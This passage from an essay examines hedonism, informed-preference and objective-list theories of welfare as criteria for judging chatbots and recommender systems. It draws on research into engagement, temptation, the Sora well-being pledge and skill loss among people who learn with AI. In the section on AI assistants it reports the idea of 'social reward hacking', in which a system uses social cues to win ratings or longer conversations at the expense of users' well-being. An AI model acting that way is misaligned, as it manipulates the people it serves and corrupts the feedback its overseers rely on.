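We can test this by comparing friendship with something that is clearly only a means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* uses money, which would be worthless if nobody ever sold anything. Once we notice this, we easily give up the idea that money is good in itself. If habit were the whole explanation, we should expect people to give up the same idea about friendship once they notice that his family's lies never reduced the businessman's pleasure. Many people don't. Some habits are stronger than others, so this doesn't prove that habit isn't the whole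 explanation, but the hedonist now needs an independent reason to distrust the reaction.

The reply is more convincing for achievement. Gregory discusses the story that Freud, who had painful jaw cancer, refused painkillers because they would have clouded his thinking and kept him from his work. Freud probably took some pleasure in knowing that he could finish the work, so his choice could have been sensible even if finishing it was good for him only because of that pleasure. If he had taken no pleasure in it, many of us would think him foolish.

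It also has some force against Sen's case. A dominated wife who is cheerful at +1 might have been at +2 with an education, money of her own and the freedom to leave, in which case she loses one unit of pleasure for every hour she lives without them. She may also tell a survey that she feels better than she does, if she has learned to call a bad day a good one. So a hedonist can object to most real deprivation, including the kind that people have got used to. In the unusual case where she would have felt no better, a critic will say that she is still worse off without her freedom, and the hedonist has to disagree. A later section covers a similar problem, which arises if a chatbot changes what its users enjoy.

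### Bad for someone, or just bad

Another reply is that we confuse what is good for a person with what is moral or admirable. Buscicchi reports a study in which Sven Nyholm asked 182 undergraduates about a doctor called Richard, who often finds his work upsetting but feels deeply fulfilled by it. In one description he treats the wounded in a Red Cross hospital, and in the other he carries out executions and painful experiments in a Nazi death camp. The descriptions of his feelings are the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, students' agreement that Richard is happy averaged 4.63 for the hospital and 3.54 for the camp, so moral views affect judgements about how someone is doing. A critic of hedonism could answer that virtue might be part of a good life, in which case the students were not confused. Nyholm concluded that virtue is part of the ordinary idea of happiness.

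The reply is most convincing for malicious pleasures. Suppose we want to punish the terrorist by making his life worse. We could stop him from enjoying the memory of his attacks, and it is hard to see how this would punish him if the enjoyment did him no good. We can say that his pleasure is disgusting, and that nobody should help him get it, without denying that it benefits him. Similarly, suppose a man enjoys using a chatbot to write cruel messages to his former wife. A hedonist can agree that the chatbot benefits him and still think that the company should make it refuse, because the benefit to the user isn't the only thing that matters.

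It is less convincing for deception. The businessman's wife and partner behaved badly, but he did not, and Gregory thinks that even if we set aside right and wrong, the businessman's life still seems worse than it might have been. We can remove the wrongdoing from the teacher's case by supposing that the company shows a notice in every session saying that the chatbot is a program with no feelings, and that she doesn't believe it. Nobody is deceiving her now, but she is just as wrong about whether anyone is there.

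Haydn's case falls somewhere in between. We might prefer his life to an oyster's because it is more admirable or because it did far more for other people. To set this aside, imagine a fire destroyed all his music before anyone else heard it. Many people would still rather have his life than the oyster's, and would want the same for their children. Gregory similarly argues that when parents hope their child won't have a severe cognitive disorder, they hope this partly for the child's own sake, and not only because of how the child would feel.

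### Adjusting pleasure for truth or desert

Some hedonists accept part of the criticism and change the theory. Feldman holds that pleasure is the attitude of being pleased about something, not a sensation. What someone is pleased about can be true or false, so Feldman can say that pleasure in something true is worth more than equal pleasure in something false. In another version, pleasure is worth more when its object deserves it, so enjoying a friend's recovery counts for more than enjoying a stranger's pain.

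Either version adds another factor to the formula:

V = Σₜ w(t) · a(t) · u(t)

Here a(t) is the adjustment for truth or desert. Suppose a(t) is 1 for true pleasures and 0.5 for false ones, and for simplicity that all of the teacher's pleasure comes from her false belief that the chatbot cares. Her hour at +3 is then worth 1.5 units. If television would still have given her 0.5 units, the chatbot benefits her by 1 unit instead of 2.5. Her neighbour is pleased that the conversation is entertaining, which is true, so the neighbour's hour is still worth 3 units.

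These results seem sensible, but nobody could calculate them from how the two women feel, because Edgeworth's perfect hedonimeter would draw the same curve for both. To find a(t), someone has to know what each woman is pleased about, whether it is true, and how much a false belief should count against her pleasure. That last number can't come from the pleasure itself. The measure now gives weight to being right about the world, or to taking pleasure in worthwhile things, even when this makes no difference to how anyone feels.

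Gregory thinks such a view is at least coherent. He compares it to an office where only the phone makes noise, but the amount of noise depends on how many people have the number. Similarly, pleasure could be the only thing that benefits us, while other facts determine how much it benefits us. However, hedonists who accept this view have to give up the experience requirement, one of hedonism's main attractions. With a truth adjustment, for example, the businessman's life gets worse on the day his wife first deceives him, although he notices nothing.

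The adjustment also causes trouble with pain. Suppose a laboratory mixes up two samples and a healthy man spends a month believing that he is dying. If pain based on a false belief counts for half, his month is only half as bad for him as the same month would be for someone who really is dying, which is very hard to believe. Feldman's approach could adjust only pleasures, but that would require a reason to treat pains differently. Adjusting for truth or desert also doesn't solve the case of the contented wife, who may be pleased about things that are both true and worthwhile, such as her children's good health.

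### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill's amendment is older and fits Haydn better. Bentham held that the simple game push-pin is as valuable as poetry if it gives as much pleasure, and critics called this a philosophy for pigs. Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the pleasures of the mind are higher than those we share with animals. On this view, Haydn's pleasure in composing is worth more than an equal amount of the oyster's.

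However, any finite weight only delays the point at which the oyster overtakes Haydn. If we count each unit of Haydn's pleasure a hundred times, his total rises from 231 to 23,100, and the oyster overtakes him after 2.31 million years instead of 23,100. We can avoid this result only if higher pleasures outweigh any amount of lower ones, and Mill does say that people would not give up some pleasures for any quantity of others. But then a single hour of poetry would be worth more to someone than a lifetime of good meals and warm baths, which is about as hard to accept as the oyster's life being better than Haydn's.

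Whether we could calculate Mill's measure from how a user feels depends on what makes a pleasure higher in quality. If higher pleasures feel different, a sufficiently detailed record of experience would be enough, but we would still need to know why that difference matters. If poetry feels better, u(t) already includes the extra value. If it feels no better but is still worth more, something about the experience other than its pleasantness makes it valuable. Quality could also depend on what the pleasure is about, so that enjoying a great poem counts for more because the poem is great. Gregory points out that someone's welfare would then depend on the value of the things they enjoy, as it does in Feldman's desert version, and they might not be able to tell how well their life was going.

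Mill's test for quality was to ask people who have experienced both pleasures which one they prefer. A company could try this by asking people who know both a companion chatbot and a close friend which they would rather spend time with. It would have to decide whose answers to trust, since some people who know both poetry and push-pin prefer push-pin. Informed people may also want things that are not pleasures, such as a friend who really cares about them, even if a convincing imitation would feel the same. If their preferences can show that one pleasure is better for us than another, Mill needs a reason to ignore those preferences when they are for something other than pleasure.

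## The case for what users want on reflection

Mill used informed people's preferences only to rank pleasures. On the desire theory that counts only reflective preferences, such preferences determine everything that benefits a person. A chatbot benefits its user when it gives them what they would want if they were informed and calm, and pleasure matters as much as they would then want it to. If someone would want nothing but the largest possible total of pleasure, the same things benefit them on this theory as on hedonism.

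Getting what you want is different from feeling satisfied. The deceived businessman felt satisfied, but he didn't have the loyal family he wanted. A thumbs-up can record that a user felt satisfied, but it can't show whether they got what they wanted.

### Actual, informed and second-order preferences

An *actual preference* is what someone wants now. On the first evening, the man who had quarrelled with his brother wanted to hear that he was right. His *informed preference*, or reflective preference, is what he would have chosen if he had foreseen the next six months with each chatbot, which was probably the even-handed one. A *second-order preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as a wish to care less about winning. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this idea well known in 1971 with the example of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it.

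Second-order preferences can rest on mistakes. Suppose a nurse wishes she didn't want to watch baking videos in the evening, because she thinks they make her lazy. If she learned that they were the reason she slept well, she might drop the wish. In that case, a chatbot that had helped her stop wanting the videos would have satisfied the second-order preference she had, but not the one she would have had if informed.

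The idea of an informed preference also needs correcting, because a student who knew everything relevant would already know the exam material and have no use for a tutor. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual self to want. The informed student could then recommend the strict tutor to the student who still has to sit the exam.

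### Why choices and pleasure both fall short

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who assumes the guest wants more and refills the bowl may be wrong, because the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right, so the host can't tell what the guest wants just from how much is gone. A company that treats engagement as evidence of what people want can make the same mistake.

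Some AI researchers try to infer people's goals from their behaviour, assuming that people choose the best option apart from random slips. In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) point out that this assumption could lead researchers to conclude that a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit really wants to smoke. Failures of self-control are not random, so collecting more data about the smoker would not correct the error.

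The objection to pleasure as a criterion comes from cases like the retired teacher and her neighbour, who enjoy the same companion chatbot equally. The teacher wants someone to care about her, and nobody in the conversation does, while the neighbour wants an entertaining hour and gets one. If they would still want these things on reflection, the neighbour benefits more, and we can conclude this without discounting the teacher's pleasure for being based on a false belief.

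The same reasoning is harder to accept in Freud's case. Suppose he had wanted, on reflection, to refuse painkillers and finish his work, but had taken no pleasure in finishing it. A hedonist would say that refusing only made him worse off, while someone who judges benefit by informed preferences would have to say it could have been good for him despite the pain.

### A user who stays too long

Kleinberg and colleagues build a mathematical model of someone watching videos or reading posts one after another. They divide the user into an impulsive *system 1*, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective *system 2*, which looks ahead. They treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences. The platform in their model tries to benefit its users, but it can observe only how long they stay, not how much they gain.

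A session works as follows.

1. System 2 decides whether to open the app by estimating what the whole session will be worth.
2. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v on average. It also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere, so the net gain is v − W.
3. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability q. Otherwise it is done, and any further items are worth nothing to it.
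4. Each item has a probability p of appealing to system 1. If it does, the user goes on to the next item without making a decision. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay.

The first item always counts, so system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. System 1 makes no difference during this part of the session, because system 2 would have stayed anyway. Once system 2 is done, the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This condition already applies to the last item that system 2 wanted, so the user sometimes leaves with no extra items at all. The probability of exactly k extra items is pᵏ(1 − p), which gives an average of p/(1 − p), and each one costs W. For the whole session,

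expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The user wants five items on average and gains 0.5 from each, or 2.5 in total. If p = 0.5, the user watches one extra item on average and loses 1. If p = 0.8, the user watches four extra items on average and loses 4. The last row of the table shows what happens if the platform raises q instead.

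| Videos | p | q | Average items | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | +1.5 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | −1.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | +3 |

Both changes lengthen the session from six items to nine, but one makes the user worse off and the other better off. A platform that measures only session length can't tell which change it has made. Similarly, people might exchange more messages with a chatbot because its answers had become more useful, or because it had started to end each answer with an offer that was hard to refuse.

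Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users correctly estimate what a session will be worth, and someone who expected to lose 1.5 would never open the app. The nine-item session in the middle row, worth −1.5, can therefore happen only if the user opens it anyway, perhaps because the videos have changed and they haven't realised how hard it has become to stop. If users do estimate correctly, sessions get longer until p reaches about 0.71, where they average 7.5 items and have zero net value to the user. If p rises any further, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only p, the value of p that produces the longest sessions leaves users with no net benefit. They think this could explain why people who publicly delete their accounts have often been among a platform's heaviest users.

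But a higher p isn't always bad, because the things that draw people in can also be worth having. Suppose that each item is worth 1.5 + 0.8p, so that more tempting videos are also better. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the net value of a session rises from 2.5 to 3.5, and sessions lengthen from five items to six. After that, net value falls while sessions keep getting longer, until they peak at p ≈ 0.86 with about 11 items and a net value of zero. A platform that maximised session length would therefore help its users over part of the range, but it couldn't tell from session lengths alone when it had stopped helping them.

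So far this argument counts against engagement but not against pleasure. A hedonist could treat v and W as amounts of pleasure and accept the calculation, provided the extra items aren't enjoyable. But people often enjoy things they can't stop doing. Suppose the four extra items in the middle row are as pleasant as the first five, at 1.5 each, and the user's time elsewhere would have given 1 per item. A hedonist would count nine items at +0.5 each, for a total of +4.5, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues count −1.5. Their figure is right only if what system 2 wants matters more than what the user enjoys, and they assume this without arguing for it.

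### Enrichment and temptation

Knowing that people overuse an app doesn't tell a developer what to recommend. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each user. *Enrichment* is what the user really wants to get from their choices, whether that is a long-term benefit or something else. *Temptation* is the item's immediate appeal, apart from its enrichment. Users choose the option with the highest value of

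choice score = λ · enrichment + (1 − λ) · temptation

where λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much weight the person gives to enrichment. The options include whatever the user could be doing away from the platform.

The scores below are invented and use λ = 0.25 for choices. The last column uses λ = 0.75 because Anwar and colleagues assume that people weight enrichment more when rating something than when choosing it.

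| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Online gambling (elsewhere) | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | |
| Exam revision (elsewhere) | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | |

If the user would otherwise gamble, recommending the documentary is useless, because they will ignore it and gamble. The science show is the best recommendation, since it is tempting enough that they will choose it over gambling, and it gives them 5 units of enrichment instead of 1. But if the platform also offers cat videos, the user will choose those and get only 1, so in this model an extra suggestion can do harm. For a student who would otherwise revise, the best recommendation is the documentary, because the student will ignore it and go back to work. Anwar and colleagues illustrate the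 problem from experience. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

To use this method, a platform has to know which items it showed each user, which one the user chose, and when the user left for something else. It also needs ratings. If people keep choosing the science show but rate the documentary higher, the platform can infer that the documentary is more enriching and less tempting. Finally, it has to know how enriching people's alternatives are on average, which it can't learn from the app's logs. Anwar and colleagues suggest short surveys about users' lives away from the platform.

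They tested their recommender on 1,000 simulated users, who received more enrichment from it than from four simpler ones in every scenario they report. They also used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the site doesn't record which films people passed over, so they simulated the choices and assumed that a rating reflects only enrichment. The results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but not that ratings reveal what people would want on reflection, because both tests assumed a link between ratings and enrichment.

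Still, the distinction is useful for chatbots. The man who quarrelled with his brother could leave an even-handed chatbot for one that takes his side. A reply that starts with his brother's grievances might be the most enriching one available and still do him no good, because he would close the app. A reply that first acknowledges how hurt he is might keep him reading long enough to see the rest. If he would approve of this on reflection, a developer who wants to respect his informed preferences can approve of it too.

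### What a company could ask

A company can't consult a fully informed and perfectly calm version of a user, so it has to ask the actual user. The simplest method is to rank items by *stated preferences*, what people say they want to see, instead of by what they click on. A later section covers experiments with such feeds. A button for seeing less of something is one way to let users say what they want. But people's answers depend on when and how they are asked. Lyngs and colleagues note that people may choose differently depending on whether the same options appear as gains or losses.

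Lyngs and colleagues discuss other measures in a fictional dialogue between executives of a company that wants to help people live the lives they really want. One executive would combine engagement with occasional user ratings, from 1 to 10, of how far they are doing what they most want to be doing. This should detect some compulsive use, but users would give their ratings while they are still facing the temptation. Another would show users a timeline of their past activities, ask how well each one matches what their ideal self would do, and try to minimise their regret.

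A third executive objects that regret is an imperfect guide. People who regret a choice might have regretted the alternative even more, and people who don't regret it may not know what they missed. The student with the strict tutor shows the second problem, because he will probably be grateful to the tutor even if he would have passed anyway.

Regret can also mean the loss from a worse choice, whether or not anyone feels it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) defines the regret of recommending an outing as how much more the best available outing is worth than the recommended one, after subtracting travel costs from both. Its system withholds a suggestion if it expects this regret to be too large. In a simulated city, ordinary recommendations left 39.7% of travellers with a worse outing than the one they would have chosen for themselves,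 and the rule cut this to 31.3%. This comparison needs a simulation, because a real evening can't be run both with and without the recommendation.

*Retrospective endorsement* extends the idea from single choices to a period of someone's life by asking users to look back and say whether they are glad they used the system. Lyngs and colleagues quote an earlier definition of a good outcome as one that the chooser is, or would be, satisfied with in retrospect after gaining the most relevant knowledge and experience. A company can survey users to find out whether they are satisfied, but it has to guess whether they would be if they knew more.

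### The Sora pledge

OpenAI offered to judge one of its own products by whether users endorsed it in retrospect. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (September 30, 2025) announced Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. In *Sora 2*, a post on his personal blog, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. If most didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would stop offering the service.

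This is a much more demanding test than a thumbs-up, because it covers users' whole lives and compares them with the lives they would otherwise have had. But an app could pass if it made 51% of its users slightly better off and the other 49% much worse off. The result would also depend on whether the survey included people who had already quit because they disliked the app. Users may misremember the six months they had, and they can only guess what those months would otherwise have been like.

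OpenAI did not include the pledge in its launch post, where it promised to poll users periodically on their well-being and said that it was not optimising the feed for time spent. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists the signals that could shape a user's feed, including views, likes, comments, remixes and requests to see less of something. Six-month judgements are not on the list and would arrive far too late to help choose the next video.

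Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported on March 24 that OpenAI was closing Sora, which was then about a week short of six months old. According to Axios, OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus and save computing power, and downloads had fallen by 45% by January. The app closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24 as the closing date for the version that developers could build into their own software. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported a plan to bring it back. The closure is no evidence that Sora failed Altman's test, because OpenAI announced it before any member of the public had six months of use to look back on, and for reasons unrelated to whether users' lives were better.

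### Wanting what is bad for you

People often want things that are bad for them. When this is because they have the facts wrong, the theory gives the right result, since an informed person would want something else. The cases are harder when someone knows all the facts and still wants what is bad for them.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him arrange to donate a kidney to his sister. He understands the risks, has thought about it for months, and would make the same choice again. The chatbot gives him what he wants on reflection. But he might be worse off afterwards, and we admire donors partly because they accept some harm to themselves. If getting what you want on reflection is always good for you, nobody who acts on a reflective preference can be making a sacrifice.

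The usual reply is to count only what people would want for their own sake. The man wants to donate for his sister's sake, so his wish doesn't count towards his own welfare. This seems right, but it is hard to explain what wanting something for your own sake means without relying on the idea of what is good for you, which the theory was supposed to define.

John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. If he would still want to do this when calm and fully informed, then on this theory a chatbot that helped him divide his lawn into squares would benefit him greatly. Some philosophers accept this, and point out that those of us who doubt it may be imagining how bored we would be. Others think that nobody who really understood friendship or music would go on counting grass. This is probably true of most people, but it is a prediction about what they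 would want. If it were false of one man, a defender of the theory would have no other reason to say that he was wasting his life.

### Goods that nobody asked for

A retired bus driver photographs a bird in his garden and asks a chatbot what it is. The chatbot tells him and mentions a birdwatching group that meets at a nearby reservoir. Ten years later, birdwatching is the best thing in his life and most of his friends are people he met there. He had never wanted any of this, so it is hard to see how the chatbot could have helped him by giving him what he wanted.

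One answer is that he had a general wish for company and for something to do, and the group satisfied it. This covers many pleasant surprises, but a surprise can also be good for someone who was already content. A better answer is that he would have wanted to join the group if he had known what it would be like. But it is hard to see how he could have known. Someone who has never cared about birds can read that others find them thrilling and remain unmoved. He may have to become a birdwatcher to understand the appeal, and by then his wants will have changed.

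His gratitude afterwards doesn't settle the matter either. If the chatbot had mentioned a chess club instead, he might now be just as grateful for chess. Each version would endorse his own life, and neither could compare the two from experience. Gabriel and colleagues expect that people may come to use AI assistants when choosing their life goals, which would make this problem common. It gets worse if the assistant influences what its users later approve of (discussed in a later section). A hedonist would say more simply that the bus driver benefited because he enjoyed the ten years more than he would have enjoyed the alternative, whatever he wanted beforehand.

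### Whether the calm self knows better

Kleinberg and colleagues identify the person with system 2, but planning ahead doesn't guarantee good judgement. A lawyer may decide after careful thought to work every weekend until she is forty, then drive to the coast with her sister on impulse. The impulse could be the better guide to what is good for her. In the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, one executive objects that people don't want to live like saints and that companies shouldn't make them feel bad about indulging themselves. Altman took a similar position on Sora. He wrote that OpenAI would try to help users with their long-term goals, but added, "if you truly just want to doom scroll and be angry, then ok".

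Defenders of informed preferences can reply that the lawyer hasn't reflected well enough. Their theory is about what she would want with full information, and she would plan differently if she knew how those weekends would feel and how many of them her sister had left. But a company can only observe or ask about the reflection people actually do, and if it corrects the lawyer's plans on her behalf, it may replace her judgement with its own. In the 1960s the programmer Warren Teitelman designed software to correct users' errors by working out what they meant, and critics objected that its corrections reflected what Teitelman would have meant.

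One of the fictional executives suggests learning from similar users with more life experience. Older lawyers, for example, could report which weekends they regret. This would give the younger lawyer some of the information she lacks, and she could still decide for herself what to make of it. Their reports would be less helpful if she cares about different things, and older lawyers can share the prejudices of their profession.

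More information may not always be enough. Someone with an eating disorder may plan calmly to eat very little, know the medical risks, and regret every meal that breaks the plan. A system that minimised her regret would help her to eat less. If we say that her illness distorts her thinking, so that she is not really reflecting calmly, we need a reason to call her plan distorted and her impulse to eat a healthy one. Her own preference can't be that reason, because she prefers the plan. A hedonist would point to the suffering that the plan will cause her. Others would say that her health and her freedom to live without the illness are good for her, whether or not she ever comes to want them.

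## The case for autonomy, skill, relationships and knowledge

Someone who thinks health and freedom are good even for people who never come to want them already accepts part of an objective list theory. If such a theory is right, a product could please its users and give them what they would choose on reflection, but still be bad for them because it weakens something on the list, such as their friendships or their autonomy (running their own lives).

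Imagine two friends, Ray and Colin, who retire from Leeds to Lisbon. Ray wears earphones that translate everything he hears and a small speaker that translates what he says, and he never learns Portuguese. Colin takes lessons and becomes fluent. Suppose their lives are equally pleasant from then on, and each gets what he would want on reflection. Hedonists and those who judge benefit by reflective preferences have to say the two are equally well off. An objective list theorist can say Colin is better off, because he knows a language and can talk to his neighbours himself. This case is less striking than the deceived businessman's, and some people will feel Ray lacks nothing, but it is closer to the choices people actually make about AI.

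### Where the list comes from

Derek Parfit named this kind of theory "objective list theory" in 1984. John Finnis had already proposed a list in 1980 that included life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Guy Fletcher's 2013 list has achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. To judge a chatbot by such a list, a researcher would have to measure each good separately, for example by testing what users know and finding out how often they see their friends.

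Aristotle offers a reason for putting some of these things on the list. He thought that people flourish by using distinctively human capacities, such as reasoning and living with others, and using them well throughout their lives. Pleasure comes with doing such things well, but it isn't what makes them worthwhile. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he remarks that nobody would choose to live with a child's mind all their life, however much they enjoyed what children enjoy. An Aristotelian would therefore look at what people do as well as what they end up with. Ray gets his lunch and his conversation, but the earphones do the part that would have exercised his mind. One difficulty is that lying is also a distinctively human capacity, so we can't work out from human nature alone which capacities are worth exercising.

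The *capability approach*, started by Amartya Sen and developed by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, focuses on what people are able to do and be. In Sen's example, someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person who fasts could eat. On this approach, we should ask what Ray could do if he wanted to. The earphones add a great deal, because without them he couldn't talk to his neighbours at all. A capability still counts if it depends on a tool, such as a wheelchair. But Ray's depends on a battery, a subscription and a company that may stop selling the product, so a careful researcher would measure what he can do with and without the earphones.

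The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed a similar list in *self-determination theory*, which holds that people do well when they satisfy three psychological needs: autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence (being effective at what they do) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Researchers measure these with questionnaires. In 2018 Dorian Peters, Rafael Calvo and Ryan adapted the theory for technology designers. They recommend asking about the needs separately at several levels, including the interface, the task and the user's life as a whole, because a product can satisfy a need at one level and frustrate it at another. Ray might feel very competent when he orders lunch but still feel left out at dinners because every joke reaches him two seconds late.

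Self-determination theory isn't an account of what welfare is, though. If the three needs matter because people who satisfy them feel better, a hedonist can agree with every finding. And the questionnaires measure whether people feel competent, not whether they are.

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software developers, touches on all three needs. It compared developers' ratings of 26 activities and experiences when programming with and without AI. With AI, the average rating was 1.17 points lower for control over the design of the code, 1.23 lower for entering deep focus, and 0.94 lower for talking problems through with peers. Ratings for fixing bugs and for solving hard problems independently hardly changed, so a manager who counted only fixed bugs would have missed the other differences. The ratings are self-reported, and fewer talks with colleagues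 may partly mean fewer interruptions.

### Attention and addiction

Critics of social media used similar ideas before anyone applied them to chatbots. James Williams, who worked at Google before he became a philosopher, argues in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) that using many apps is like following a satnav that takes you somewhere you didn't want to go. He distinguishes three kinds of freedom of attention that people can lose this way.

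A man picks up his phone to ring his mother and watches football clips for half an hour instead. He has lost what Williams calls the *spotlight*, the ability to do what he set out to do. If this happens most evenings, he rarely rings her, although he wants to be a better son. He has then lost the *starlight*, the ability to live by his longer-term goals and values. If he is so rarely alone with his thoughts that he stops asking what sort of son he wants to be, he has lost the *daylight*, the ability to work out what is worth wanting.

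Someone who judges benefit by reflective preferences can say that the missed phone call was bad because the man wanted to make it. The loss of daylight is harder for them to explain. They can say that what counts is what he would want if he reflected on it. But a company can only ask real users, and its product may have weakened their ability to reflect.

Researchers could measure the spotlight by asking people, as they pick up their phones, what they intend to do, and comparing the answers with what they then do. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song used another method in a randomised experiment with about 2,000 smartphone users, published in 2022. People who could set limits on their own future screen time spent substantially less time on social media, which suggests that they had been using it more than they wanted to. In the economists' model, self-control problems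 account for 31% of social media use.

In *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (2021), Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argue that social media companies wrong their users by addicting them, because this harms users without justification and in a way that is demeaning and exploitative. A platform can learn from each user's behaviour what will keep that user scrolling, whereas a cigarette is the same for every smoker. To apply their criterion, a researcher would need evidence of addiction, such as repeated failures to cut down or continued use despite obvious harm, and not just evidence of heavy use.

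This is a claim about how companies should treat people, and it can support objections that hedonism can't. A hedonist has to approve of the woman's late night with her chatbot if she could sleep in afterwards, even if she was unable to stop. Someone who agrees with Bhargava and Velasquez could object to a company that designed the chatbot to keep her from stopping, if being unable to stop is itself a harm.

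### Criteria for AI assistants

Social media mainly takes people's time, but an AI assistant can also do their thinking, write their messages and keep them company. Denton and colleagues divide well-being into four facets and describe, for each, what users gain immediately and what they may lose through repeated use. The table's last column adds an example of what a study could measure.

| Facet | Immediate gain | Possible loss over time | Possible measure |
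|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | less mental effort, faster work | critical thinking, recall, expertise | a test without the AI |
| Social health | advice, practice, company | patience with other people, skill at resolving conflicts | how users and their friends get on a year later |
| Affective well-being | comfort at any hour | the ability to cope with upset | how users recover from a bad day without the chatbot |
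| Identity and agency | a private place to explore who they are, confidence | trust in their own judgement, a sense that their work is theirs | whether users can explain and stand by their decisions |

Pleasure counts in this scheme mainly under affective well-being, so a chatbot that cheers people up can still do badly on the other three facets. Denton and colleagues don't think these losses are inevitable. They cite research in which people who worked with AI but kept control over the main ideas still felt the result was their own. They also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, in which early productivity gains came with a gradual erosion of expertise.

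Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, start from the three needs of self-determination theory. They define *socioaffective alignment* as fitting an AI system to people's goals while allowing for the influence that the system and the user have on each other. Over months of conversation, an assistant may change both what its user wants and how the user judges it. A good rating may then be a result of the relationship instead of an independent check on it. They call it *social reward hacking* when a system uses social cues to get longer conversations, personal disclosures or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being, whether or not the company or the user intends it.

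Kirk and colleagues link each need to a dilemma. Instant help may give people only a shallow sense of competence, whereas some discomfort now could help them improve. Once an assistant has shaped its user's preferences, it is hard to say which choices are still the user's own, which is a problem for autonomy. As for relatedness, a companion chatbot may relieve loneliness but leave someone less able to compromise with other people. To measure all this, researchers would have to follow real users for months, repeat the same questions about the three needs, and ask people whether they approve of how they have changed. (A later section covers experiments on mood and loneliness.)

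### What people can do without the AI

Skill is easier to measure, because researchers can take the AI away and see what people can do. Liu, Christian and colleagues did this in three randomised experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). Some participants practised fractions or reading comprehension with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others practised without AI. In the fractions experiments, the AI already had the solutions, so participants could get a correct answer by typing one word. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

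| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers, so more weak participants may have stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on a short test before the practice. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, though it was significant in the reading experiment.

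How people use the AI also seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the participants with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the people who never had AI. These groups had done about equally well on the first test. But people chose how to use the AI, so we can't be sure that asking for answers caused the drop.

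Liu and colleagues treat skipping problems as a sign that people had become less persistent. Skipping could also be a reasonable response to losing a helpful tool, since everyone received the same pay however many problems they solved. The tests came immediately after people lost access to the AI, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half of them could ask an AI assistant for help, and then everyone took a quiz without it. The programmers with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 and did not complete the tasks significantly faster. Both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks, so measuring pleasure during the session would have revealed little about who was learning.

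Quiz scores also varied widely with how the programmers used the AI. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while the four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. With groups this small, Shen and Tamkin's figures are useful only as a guide to what to test next.

People may prefer to use an AI even when they notice what they lose by using it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an AI agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent met more of the game's requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When all the students then extended their games with only the chatbot's help, the agent's users did not do much better than the others, despite starting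 from better code. They still preferred the agent, though they recognised that they understood their code less well. Even the students who had used the chatbot leaned towards an agent for future tasks, rating it 3.9 out of 5 against 2.7 for the chatbot.

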